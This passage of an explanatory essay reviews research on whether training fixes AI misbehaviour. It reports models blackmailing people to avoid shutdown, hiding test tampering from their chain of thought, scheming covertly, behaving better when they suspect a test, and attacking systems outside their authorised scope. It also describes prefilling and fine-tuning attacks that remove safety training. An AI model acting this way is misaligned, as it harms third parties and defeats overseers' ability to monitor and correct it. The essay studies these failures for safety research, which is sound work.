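More direct evidence about blackmail comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the test. Lynch and colleagues report that its blackmail rate on the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being in a test. Part of its good score therefore depended on recognising the test. OpenAI also states that awareness of evaluation has influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests. More tests won't reveal this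 problem if the model recognises them as tests. An accurate self-explanation would, but a model may recognise a test without writing that it does. Researchers had to intervene on the model's internal activity to find the 7% rate.

### Changes to the first few words

Training can also teach a model to begin its answer safely while changing little of what follows. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call this shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model writes one at a time. When the researchers gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained Meta model, it began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

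The base model, without safety training, complied with 68.6% of these instructions. But when the researchers wrote "I apologize, but I cannot" at the start of its answer and let it continue, only 2.1% of its answers were harmful. Pre-training had already taught it that a text which begins by refusing usually goes on refusing. Safety training can therefore get most of its reward by making those opening words more likely. The probability of a harmful answer is

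p(harmful answer) = p(its first words) × p(the rest, given the first words)

Suppose a model starts a harmful answer with probability 0.5 and, once it has started, continues with probability 0.9. The probability of the whole answer is then 0.45. If training lowers the first probability to 0.001 but leaves the second unchanged, the probability of the whole answer falls to 0.0009 and the model looks safe. But if an attacker can supply the first words of the answer, the model still produces the rest with probability 0.9.

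Qi and colleagues found this weakness in the real model by supplying the start of a harmful answer. They then trained the model further on 256 harmful requests. In half of the training cases, the example answer began with up to 100 tokens of harmful content and broke off into a refusal. The success rates of the attack before and after were:

| Harmful tokens supplied | Original model | After further training |
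|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

Ordinary training rarely includes examples of recovering from a harmful opening. People who write example answers for training don't start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse halfway through a sentence. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no practice in recovering from one.

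Fine-tuning can also easily undo the shallow change. Six updates on 100 harmful examples raised the original model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the probabilities of the first few tokens changed most. When Qi and colleagues used a training formula that kept those probabilities close to their original values, a similar attack resulted in a rate of 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for standard fine-tuning.

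Later papers have refined this account. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the pattern to a training signal that concentrates on early tokens. It calls the pattern inevitable, which is too strong, since Qi and colleagues' extra examples changed the later tokens as well. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess the request and commit to a decision before replying, so most of the difference that training makes lies in the assessment and around the decision. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that signs of a safety assessment persist inside a model deep into its response. Inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through the response can bring out these signs and trigger a refusal. A model may therefore keep writing even when it has the information it needs to stop.

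A refusal can also depend on a superficial feature of the request. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) describes models that learn to refuse because of words like "exploit", which are common in safety training data but appear in harmless questions too.

A model would probably explain its refusal by saying that the request was harmful, whether its correction was shallow or deep. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that explanation, because deactivating neurons critical for reasoning made the model reason much worse but hardly changed its refusals. An accurate explanation would have to mention the opening words of the answer or the keyword in the request, and nothing in ordinary safety training teaches a model to notice either. A tester can easily detect the influence of both by supplying five words of a harmful answer or putting "exploit" in a harmless request.

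### Dispositions that training bypasses

Some researchers have looked for the same problem in the weights. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 medium, a small early model that often continued prompts with insults and obscenities. They identified components of the network that made such words more likely when active. They then trained the model with direct preference optimisation on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, which lowered its average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208.

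Training left the toxic components almost unchanged. It made tiny changes throughout the network, which together shifted the network's internal activity away from the patterns that activated those components. When the researchers made seven of the components much easier to activate, toxicity returned to 0.458. They concluded that training had bypassed the capability rather than removed it.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) repeated the analysis on four models and corrected part of this explanation. Reduced activity in the most toxic neurons accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of the improvement. The rest came from small shifts in a great many neurons, including some that promoted the opposite of toxicity. But the weights again changed very little, so DPO still left most of the original mechanism in place.

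This matters less in normal use, where a model that can still produce insults may never do so. Lee and colleagues multiplied the relevant weights by ten, which no user of a chatbot can do. The finding matters more if someone fine-tunes the model again or finds an unusual prompt. GPT-2 could not have reported any of this from reading its own output, and an ordinary test of its behaviour would have shown only the lower toxicity score. Testers could still have found the weakness by fine-tuning a copy or searching for prompts that elicit insults, then measuring toxicity again.

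### Training the reasoning text instead of the behaviour

Developers may be tempted to correct the chain of thought itself, since it sometimes states an intention to misbehave. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend using this text for monitoring while warning that the opportunity may be fragile. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* explains that the text may contain information that training rewards a model for keeping out of its outputs, such as an intent to misbehave. If training penalises the text too, that advantage may disappear. The reward becomes

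reward = task score − penalty for suspicious reasoning

Suppose a model can solve a coding task honestly 40% of the time, but can always pass by tampering with the tests. A pass earns 1 point, and the penalty is also 1 point. Honest work earns 0.4 on average. Tampering after writing out the plan earns 0, so the penalty discourages it, but tampering without writing out the plan earns 1. If the model can tamper successfully without writing out the plan, training will favour doing so.

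In 2025, OpenAI researchers found that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could remove such reasoning from its text while the cheating continued. Developers who watched only the text would have concluded that their correction had worked.

The size of the effect probably depends on how strongly training acts on the text. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini, during reinforcement learning. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It expects enough pressure of this kind to degrade monitorability, and says it still aims not to grade chains of thought. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside reviewer from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis.

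Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. A company can therefore train on a model's reasoning by accident even if its policy is not to.

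Asking for a self-explanation is a poor way to detect this failure, because the model has learned in training to leave out the incriminating part. Developers can test the behaviour more directly by checking whether the code works on tests that the model couldn't alter. The model's words may still help when the misconduct is harder to see in the result. OpenAI found that asking follow-up questions, and monitoring the reasoning a model writes in response, can improve detection. Developers therefore have a reason not to penalise the model for what it writes in that reasoning, even when it reveals the behaviour they want to remove.

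## Does training on reasons correct more than training on actions?

A model can learn different rules from the same examples of good behaviour. Developers can try to narrow down which rule it learns by including the reasons for each action in the training text. Anthropic did this after its Claude 4 models blackmailed people in tests, and Kutasov and colleagues compared the results with those of training on actions alone.

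### Refusals with and without ethical reasoning

The comparison used three honeypot evaluations, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average. Its pre-training ended before Anthropic published the scenarios, so its pre-training data couldn't have included them.

Kutasov and colleagues thought the model was falling back on what it had learned about AIs from fiction. To test this, they changed the AI's name in a sabotage scenario. Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the prompt used a random name instead of Claude. Safety training seems to have linked good conduct partly to a character called Claude, although Sonnet 4 still misbehaved fairly often under that name.

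The researchers tried training Sonnet 4 on situations much like the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a rival AI. The researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the unethical option, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on them. The misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%.

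They then added an instruction to the system prompt while the model wrote its responses, and removed it before training. The most effective version described an assistant that thinks carefully about the role of AI agents, opposes deception, and objects openly to unjust rules but leaves the final decision to humans. Training on these responses lowered the rate to about 3%.

The assistant refuses in both sets of transcripts, but its reasoning differs. In one transcript written without the instruction, an assistant that assesses damaged boats could sabotage a rival system. It writes at length about vessel safety and rejects sabotage in a couple of sentences. In one written with the instruction, an assistant concludes that changing performance data would falsify records, and that it should instead argue openly against the unfair measure behind the dispute. The results were similar when the researchers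 cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

### Advice about someone else's dilemma

In the most efficient dataset, the user rather than the assistant faces a dilemma. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and asks for advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid must get human approval before using any defence that might affect more than 10% of the network. Attacks now move faster than the approvals, so he asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%. Claude declines to pick a number. It asks what caused an earlier automated blackout, suggests approving some responses in advance, and says that operations staff and executives should share the decision.

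| Training data | Amount | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Refusals in scenarios like the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Refusals with ethical reasoning | About 29 million tokens | About 3% |
| Refusals with ethical reasoning, larger set | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users in dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on the advice matched the results of training on the largest set of near-test scenarios, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. It also did better on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misconduct. Training on near-test scenarios had not reduced misalignment on that kind of assessment. Training on the advice came closer to a real correction, as defined here, because it improved behaviour in situations unlike the training examples.

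After this training, the model's reasoning in the blackmail scenario also changed. In one transcript, it lists blackmail as an option and rejects it because it would be coercing someone in order to survive. It also considers gossiping to the leadership about the affair, raising concerns about the schedule, and looking for a technical way to survive. It then decides to comply with the shutdown because the company's leaders approved it and had the right to.

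To produce the advice, Claude wrote a scenario based on part of Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should think and behave, and then revised the scenario. Next, it drafted a response with instructions to follow the constitution. Finally, it reviewed the conversation alongside the relevant passage and rewrote the response to fit the passage better. When the researchers did not have the scenarios revised, the misalignment rate was 2%, which is within the margin of error. When they did not have the responses rewritten, it was 19%, hardly better than no training.

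### Justifications are not reports of causes

None of this training required Sonnet 4 to explain correctly why it had blackmailed anyone. In the power-grid conversation, Claude gives the architect reasons for being careful about automation. Those reasons may be good, but they don't explain why Sonnet 4 threatened an engineer.

Kutasov and colleagues turned off extended thinking, the private reasoning stage before an answer, for all the datasets in this comparison. They use "reasoning" to mean the explanation the assistant gives in its visible response. So they did not train the model to record its hidden deliberations more accurately.

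The texts don't even fully explain the behaviour of the model that wrote them. In the transcript about performance data, the assistant writes that it is "explicitly opposed to deception", which closely follows an instruction in its prompt. The researchers removed that instruction before training, so in the finished example the principle appears to be the assistant's own. The example is useful for training, but it poorly explains why the model wrote what it did.

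The researchers used honeypots and experiments on the training data to identify the fault, then used the advice to teach the model why such conduct is wrong. These results are evidence that teaching the reasons for good behaviour helps, but they don't show any benefit from an accurate self-explanation.

### Documents and stories

If the model had learned bad conduct from stories about AIs, stories about well-behaved AIs might counteract it. Kutasov and colleagues tested this by training base models on synthetic documents, which another model had written to resemble ordinary pre-training material. Some were blog posts, podcast transcripts and essays about the constitution, and others were fictional stories about AIs that behaved in line with it. The researchers then added a small amount of ordinary chat training so that the models could hold a conversation.

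Training on just 14 million tokens of stories alone significantly reduced misalignment. A large mixture of documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The starting rate was higher than Sonnet 4's 22% because it covers only blackmail, in models that had received much less post-training. Many of the stories described an AI handling a difficult conversation, with narration showing it setting boundaries or dealing with self-criticism. The stories were not about blackmail or situations like the honeypots. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents reduced blackmail and other honeypot failures by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

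The models that remembered more of the constitution also tended to answer open questions more in line with it and to blackmail less, which suggests that they learned more than how to recite it. But what the models learned about Claude's beliefs did not fully carry over to the beliefs they stated as their own. Models, even Claude Opus 4.5, gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe.

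The researchers also tested whether reinforcement learning would erase the benefit, using four versions of a model about the size of Claude Haiku. One had only general fine-tuning. The other three had also learned from documents about the constitution, and two of those had received carefully written examples about harmlessness or the model's values. After further reinforcement learning, the three versions with additional training kept their advantage on the honeypots and the wider assessment. The general version also improved, which is part of the evidence that later training had not caused the blackmail.

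That was an easy test of persistence, because the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in an environment that rewards cheating. The experiments mostly used mid-sized and small Claude models, and the researchers don't fully understand why some of the methods work. They warn that other companies' models may respond differently, and call for other laboratories to repeat the work.

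### Reasons, quality or character?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model must learn why good behaviour makes sense. The drop from 15% to 3% supports this, because both datasets contained refusals and the one with more ethical reasoning worked better. But the extra instruction also encouraged the assistant to document problems and object openly, so the model learned from better conduct as well as better arguments.

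The rewriting experiment suggests that the quality of the responses matters. The responses that led to the 19% rate already gave advice and reasons, and the model had written them under an instruction to follow the constitution. Including reasons therefore did little by itself. Rewriting may have improved the arguments, the practical advice and the tone all at once. To separate these effects, researchers would have to keep the advice the same and vary only the reasons.

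One of Kutasov and colleagues' changes added no reasons. They took reinforcement-learning exercises in which users made harmful requests, added descriptions of tools, and made the system prompts more varied. The tools were never useful, and the users' requests stayed the same. Performance on the honeypots still improved slightly but significantly faster than with the original exercises, so some of the benefit of better safety data must come from its variety.

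The results from the stories and the experiment with names suggest another explanation, which is that training changes how the model represents the character it plays. A model that represents the assistant as a decent person might refuse to blackmail anyone without having learned an argument against blackmail. The stories also explain why the characters act as they do, so their results can't distinguish this explanation from the model learning reasons.

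Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating the effect of reasons in *Model Spec Midtraining*, though not independently, since Li and Wichers were Anthropic fellows and Kutasov co-advised them. They fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on the same statements about cheese, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. Before that, they trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to pro-American values. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second expressed more pro-American opinions about culture and economics. The fine-tuning examples were identical, so the earlier documents must have caused the difference.

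According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the training documents had to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value, and including both in the data wasn't enough. This is good evidence that explanations affect how a model generalises from examples. However, a document that explains why an assistant likes cream cheese also describes the assistant's character, so the effect of the explanation may not be fully separable from the effect of the character description.

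In the cheese experiment, the researchers invented two different explanations for the same preferences, and both worked even though neither described why Llama had preferred anything before training. If a trained model chooses cheap furniture because it has learned to value affordability, the training has made that explanation roughly true of the model. A correction may therefore produce an accurate explanation even if the developer didn't have one at the start.

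Li and colleagues also tried the method on more serious misconduct. In their tests, a model working as a company's email agent finds out that it may be replaced, and can leak data or endanger an employee to prevent this. Their specification explained why fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model should distrust arguments that the end justifies the means. Training on documents about the specification, followed by example conversations, lowered the misalignment rate from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training on example conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents, lowered the rates only to 48% and 14%.

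The documents' advantage shrank with more data. When Li and colleagues increased the number of examples to 80,000, Qwen3-32B reached almost zero misalignment after training only on the conversations with written reasoning. For that model, the documents mostly reduced the number of examples needed, at least on a test where both methods could bring misalignment close to zero.

Another experiment compared reasons with more detailed rules, using three specifications that shared the same five rules. One stated only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and the third added enough subrules to match the length of the explanations. Both additions reduced misalignment, so explanations are not the only way to make training generalise. Explanations were more effective than subrules against one failure, in which a model twisted its own safety policy to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B this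 happened 20% of the time with only the rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

### Training a model to reason about rules

Anthropic's advice data put reasons in the visible answer. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier four-step method from OpenAI that puts the reasons in the chain of thought.

1. A reasoning model without safety training receives a request together with OpenAI's rules for that kind of request. It discusses the relevant rules in its chain of thought and then answers.
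2. A judge model that can consult the rules scores each result several times. The researchers use the lowest score, in case one reading missed a problem, and keep only the best results.
3. They remove the rules from the prompt and fine-tune the model on the request, the chain of thought and the answer. The model now has to recall the rules for itself.
4. In reinforcement learning, the judge scores further answers against the rules, but cannot see the chain of thought. This reduces the risk of rewarding reasoning that merely looks good.

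When a user asked how to make a convincing disabled-parking permit, for example, OpenAI's o1 reasoned that this meant forging an official document, recalled that its policy prohibited such help, and refused. o1 also resisted jailbreaks much better than the older GPT-4o. Against the most effective tenth of jailbreak techniques for each request, o1 scored 0.88 for safety and GPT-4o scored 0.37. o1 also refused fewer harmless questions that sounded dangerous. But o1 was more capable in other ways too, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the method contributed.

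In a more controlled experiment, researchers removed all encoded and non-English examples from the safety training of a version of o1-mini, then tested it on harmful requests that were encoded or written in other languages. It passed 97% of the encoded tests and 69% of the multilingual ones, compared with 65% and 44% for a version with no safety training. A version trained on all the examples did no better. The method therefore corrected behaviour well outside its training data. But the baseline had no safety training, so the result doesn't show that training on the same answers without the reasoning would have generalised less well.

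Deliberative alignment also made the chain of thought cite rules more accurately. For requests that the model should refuse, it mentioned the right category of rule 75% of the time, compared with 27% without safety training. This shows that the model can find the relevant justification, but the rule may not have caused the refusal. One word in the request could have determined the refusal before the model wrote out the policy that fits.

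Some unsafe behaviour can also survive training on reasons. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) examined smaller models that had learned safety reasoning from teacher models. The smaller models were less safe than their teachers, and their answers varied between safe and unsafe, which the researchers traced to the base model. Generating several answers and filtering out those that resembled the base model's unsafe behaviour improved safety on three benchmarks. The smaller models could evidently give safer answers than they typically did, but the training had not made them do so reliably.

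### The anti-scheming study

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research applied deliberative alignment to scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while hiding them from the people in charge. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes how they trained versions of two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a general specification against scheming before acting. They measured how often the models took covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. Across a range of tests, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

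OpenAI acknowledges that rare but serious failures remained. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, some models misquoted the rules to justify bad behaviour, and occasionally claimed that a goal required deception. Li and colleagues later found the same habit in models trained on rules alone. Training a model to reason from a text doesn't ensure that it will do so honestly.

The models also often wrote that they were probably being tested, and the training made such remarks more explicit. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed this idea from the chain of thought and decreased when they added it. In one comparison, removing it raised the rate from 13% to 24%. The 13% matches o3's rate before training, so these figures may describe the untrained model and can't be used to work out how much of the thirtyfold improvement depended on recognising tests.

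These edits show that the written remark affected what the model did. A chain of thought in which the model writes "this is likely a test" before behaving well may be more informative than one in which it recites a rule against deception, because the remark gives developers a reason to doubt that the good behaviour would continue outside tests. OpenAI says the results may be confounded in this way.

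But recognising a test may not explain all of a model's good behaviour. Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested in the blackmail scenario. The share of responses that mentioned a test fell from 71% to 3%, but in most runs the model still declined to blackmail anyone and gave ethical reasons. The experiment comes from Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which also introduced a way of training on reasons without training on actions.

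### Training only the reflection

The method, called counterfactual reflection training, is based on the paper's main claim that a model reasons silently with the same internal representations it uses to put concepts into words. If this is right, changing what a model would say when asked to reflect should also change how it acts when it isn't asked.

Anthropic's researchers took 10,000 tasks from the environments used for reinforcement learning, had Claude Haiku 4.5 begin each one, and stopped it at a random point. In some cases it had already done something wrong, in others it might be about to, and others were chosen at random. They then added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To produce a good answer, they showed the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution and asked it to apply the relevant ones in its own words. They removed the principles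 and fine-tuned the model on its answer alone. In symbols, training reduced

loss = −Σ ln p(next token of the reflection | unfinished task, question, reflection so far)

The sum covers only the tokens of the reflection, so it doesn't directly reward the model for continuing the task honestly. But the model uses the same weights to process the task and to write about it, so training that improves the reflection can also change how the model handles the task.

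In one training example, the model is asked to make a failing software test pass. It replaces the code that should save a form with a line that always returns "False", and the reflection describes this as deceptive. In another, the model has found the failing check but hasn't yet acted, and the reflection is about the temptation to delete it.

The researchers then tested the model without asking it to reflect. In one benchmark, an agent has failed to find a software bug, has inserted one, and must write a progress report. Training reduced the average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, where 0 means openly admitting the fabrication and 1 means presenting the bug as real. In another benchmark, the system prompt gives the model a professional role and a hidden instruction to deceive. For example, a legal assistant is told to exaggerate risks to increase fees. The deception score fell from 0.38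 to 0.05, mostly because the model more often refused the instruction and told the user about it.

To find out why, the researchers used a tool that lists the words a model's internal activity makes it more likely to say, now or later. After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" became more prominent while the model processed the test prompts, before it wrote anything. Suppressing the representations of 176 such words raised the trained model's dishonesty score from 0.07 to 0.22, while the original model's stayed at 0.25. Nearly all the improvement on that benchmark therefore depended on those concepts. On the deception benchmark, suppressing 63 words raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23, but also raised the original model's from 0.38 to 0.48, so only part of that improvement depended on those words.

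Of these methods, this one comes closest to training a model to explain its own fault. A reflection that calls the altered code deceptive describes the act correctly and gives a reason against it. But it doesn't have to identify what made Haiku take the shortcut, and many of the unfinished tasks contained no misconduct to explain. The researchers supplied the principles, and training made the model more likely to recall them when they were relevant.

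### Reflection compared with inoculation

A small independent experiment compared this method with inoculation prompting, in which training prompts include a request for the unwanted behaviour so that it doesn't become the default. The experiment tested a narrow kind of sycophancy in Qwen3-8B, using conversations where a user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers. During ordinary fine-tuning, the user was always right and the model learned to respond with praise. When users were wrong, the fine-tuned model agreed with them 52.23% of the time.

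For inoculation, the experimenters repeated the training with an instruction to praise the user and agree whether or not the answer was correct, then tested the model without that instruction. For reflection, they started with the already sycophantic model and trained it only on reflections about what should matter in the conversation.

| Measure | Inoculation | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with users who were wrong | 5.19% | 1.78% |
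| Disputed users who were right | 14.7% | 54.3% |
| Agreed with wrong users when told to always agree | 97.4% | 37.4% |

Reflection did better at reducing excessive agreement, but the model then disputed more than half of the correct answers, compared with 13.2% for the untrained model. Excessive disagreement had partly replaced the original fault. The model had not learned to judge whether a user is right, so it doesn't count as corrected, just as a model that refuses every request wouldn't.

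The sycophancy was harder to restore after reflection than after inoculation. A system prompt telling the model always to agree brought it back almost completely after inoculation, but much less after reflection. At the network's most sensitive layer, strengthening a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy raised agreement with wrong users from 0% to 46% after inoculation, but only to 4% after reflection. This resistance isn't necessarily a sign of better judgement, because a tendency to dispute everything might also make agreement harder to restore.

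This side effect also matters for Anthropic's results. Every transcript in its fabrication benchmark contained an invented bug, and every role in its deception benchmark contained a hidden instruction to deceive. A model that confessed to misconduct whether or not there had been any would do well on both. To rule out this explanation for the results, researchers would need to add honest transcripts and harmless roles and count the false confessions.

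The comparison is too small to show which method is better in general. It used one model, one random seed and one artificial arithmetic task, with a form of fine-tuning that saves memory by storing the model's weights at low precision. The two methods were also used at different stages, inoculation to prevent the sycophancy while the model was learning and reflection to repair it afterwards.

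## Does a model that explains its fault correctly stop committing it?

Suppose a coding agent deletes a failing test instead of repairing the program. When a developer asks why, the agent answers that its instructions required all tests to pass by five o'clock and that deleting the test was the quickest way to achieve that. The developer reruns the task without the deadline, and this time the agent repairs the program. The explanation was accurate, but whether the agent deletes the next failing test depends on how the explanation is used.

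### Where an explanation can have an effect

What a model does depends on its weights and on its context, meaning the text it is processing at the time. Answering a question leaves the weights as they were. If θ stands for the weights, the developer should distinguish three probabilities:

- p(delete | task; θ), when a new conversation begins with the same kind of task
- p(delete | task, explanation; θ), when the explanation is still in the context
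- p(delete | task; θ′), when training on the explanation has changed the weights to θ′

If the agent deleted tests in 30% of such tasks before the developer's question, it will still do so in 30% of new conversations, however good its answer was. With the explanation in the context, the rate may fall or stay the same. Training on the explanation may also lower it, much as counterfactual reflection training made Claude Haiku 4.5 more honest by training it only on its reflections.

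A model can describe its fault correctly when asked without being disposed to avoid it. It also may not have that description available when it acts. The model in Kutasov and colleagues' blackmail transcript did have the correct description available when it acted, but it was not disposed to avoid the fault.

### Naming a stereotype and still relying on it

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, compared how well six models identified the writers of exam answers with how they explained their mistakes. Three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, had answered a question about happiness by hand. The youngest wrote formally and cautiously, while the oldest joked about hockey tickets. The models had to match the answers to the writers' ages and sexes and state their confidence. In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed the true matches and asked the model what had led to its choices.

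The table gives each model's accuracy and confidence when given the answers without any background, and how many of its later explanations contained "stereotype" or a related word.

| Model | Correct matches | Stated confidence | Explanations mentioning stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
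| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

Random matching would be right a third of the time. DeepSeek V4 was the least accurate model and the most confident, and it gave the 17-year-old's answer to an adult in 38 of 42 sessions. It was also by far the most likely to admit to stereotyping. In one explanation, it acknowledged treating enthusiasm for sport and a grammatical slip as signs of adolescence. Lee concludes that the quality of a model's self-diagnosis doesn't track the quality of its judgement.

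That conclusion depends mostly on DeepSeek's results. Among the other five models, the three more accurate ones mentioned stereotypes more often than the two less accurate ones. DeepSeek also had more mistakes to explain, since it made at least one in 39 of its 42 sessions without background, compared with 3 of 36 for Claude. But this can't fully explain why it mentioned stereotypes so often, because Grok and GPT-4o made mistakes nearly as often and rarely mentioned them. The models also wrote their explanations after learning the right answers, when "I relied on a stereotype" is easy to say. Lee counted words without checking whether each explanation was true.

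The study doesn't test whether explaining the mistake would have prevented the next one. Each session started afresh, so DeepSeek never had an earlier explanation in its context, and Lee didn't give it a second set of answers within a session. Lee therefore doesn't claim that the model failed to learn. The fault isn't a safety failure, and the study used only three short texts on one topic.

Another part of the experiment addresses the question more directly. Before some sessions, Lee added a sentence asking the model to consider that writers may adapt their style to their audience, as a student might for a teacher. A model needed to take this into account to place the 17-year-old correctly. With the added sentence, GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 63% to 84%. DeepSeek, the model that named its stereotyping most readily afterwards, went from 23% to 18%, which is not a detectable change.

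### Recognising a limit and crossing it

In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The tests were difficult cybersecurity exercises in which other language models simulated the outside world. The testers had switched off the filters that normally block such activity.

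OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a subset of runs that were more likely to lead Astra out of bounds, the model considered the scope of the exercise in its chain of thought every time but still often attacked targets outside that scope. It tried to ask for permission in 81% of cases. In 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, and in some of these it recognised in its reasoning that the messages were automated.

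Astra attacked out-of-scope targets far less often when given a clearer instruction. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the scope description didn't specify whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when the testers ruled out internet access more explicitly.

This makes the 60 cases harder to interpret. A model that considers the scope of its task hasn't necessarily concluded that a target is forbidden, and the original wording allowed a convenient reading. The 2 remaining cases are clearer examples of crossing a stated limit, but they are very rare. The testers eliminated most of the problem by putting a definite rule in the context, without Astra explaining its earlier conduct.

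Astra also often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and was sometimes right. If it attacked only when it had correctly recognised a simulation, the results would be weaker evidence about what it would do to real systems. AISI responds that, in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described real systems as simulated before acting against them.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports AISI's comparison of Astra with two older models. Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. The system card's counts are different and can't be combined with these percentages. Astra often asked for permission and the older models never did, yet Astra exceeded its permission most often, though the older models may also have been less capable of completing an attack.

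### Reminders wear off

Anthropic tested how words affect a model in the middle of misconduct. During a security exercise, a configuration error gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access it was not supposed to have. It acted against real outside systems while writing that they were part of a simulation. Researchers later replayed the transcript from chosen points, with some text changed or added, and recorded what the model did next.

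In one experiment, researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing in the context, the model stopped at once in 90% of replays. With one turn of the model's own activity after the reminder, it stopped in 55%, with two turns in 45%, and with three in 40%. The reminder was still in the context every time, so having a rule in the context is evidently not enough for a model to apply it reliably. The researchers suspect that a model's recent activity gives it a kind of momentum.

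They also interrupted Mythos 5 to ask whether its actions might affect real systems. Sometimes it admitted a small chance of harm, and they asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it resolved the inconsistency by withdrawing the admission and declaring that everything was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

When the model was about to commit to a harmful plan, the researchers added evidence that the systems were real. The share of replays in which it wrote that they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. The model dropped its original plan only when it read an explicit statement that it had reached a live system on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan in 22% of replays.

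These replays began with a transcript full of misconduct, which may have encouraged more of it, so the percentages don't show how often Mythos 5 would misbehave from a fresh start. Other models responded differently. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company, assuming it was part of the exercise, and became significantly less likely to proceed when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model, unlike Mythos 5, was willing to acknowledge its biased reasoning when questioned. It had originally stopped its attack when it realised the target was real, but it carried on in most replays, so its willingness to admit bias did not guarantee better conduct.

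Admitting that an act may do harm doesn't explain what caused the act, so these experiments don't refute the claim that an accurate causal explanation is enough to stop the behaviour. But they make that claim hard to believe, because a sentence describing the momentum that apparently kept Mythos 5 going would have to be enough to stop the model. Researchers could test this by adding such a sentence to the transcript and comparing its effect with that of a plausible but false explanation.

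### Self-correction without outside feedback

A model may correct itself more easily if it reflects on a draft before anyone acts on it. Researchers first studied this mainly with mathematical and factual problems. Self-Refine, a 2023 method, has a model criticise and rewrite its own output. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Reflect* that this kind of repeated refinement has improved mathematical reasoning and dialogue, but that other researchers have questioned how well it works.

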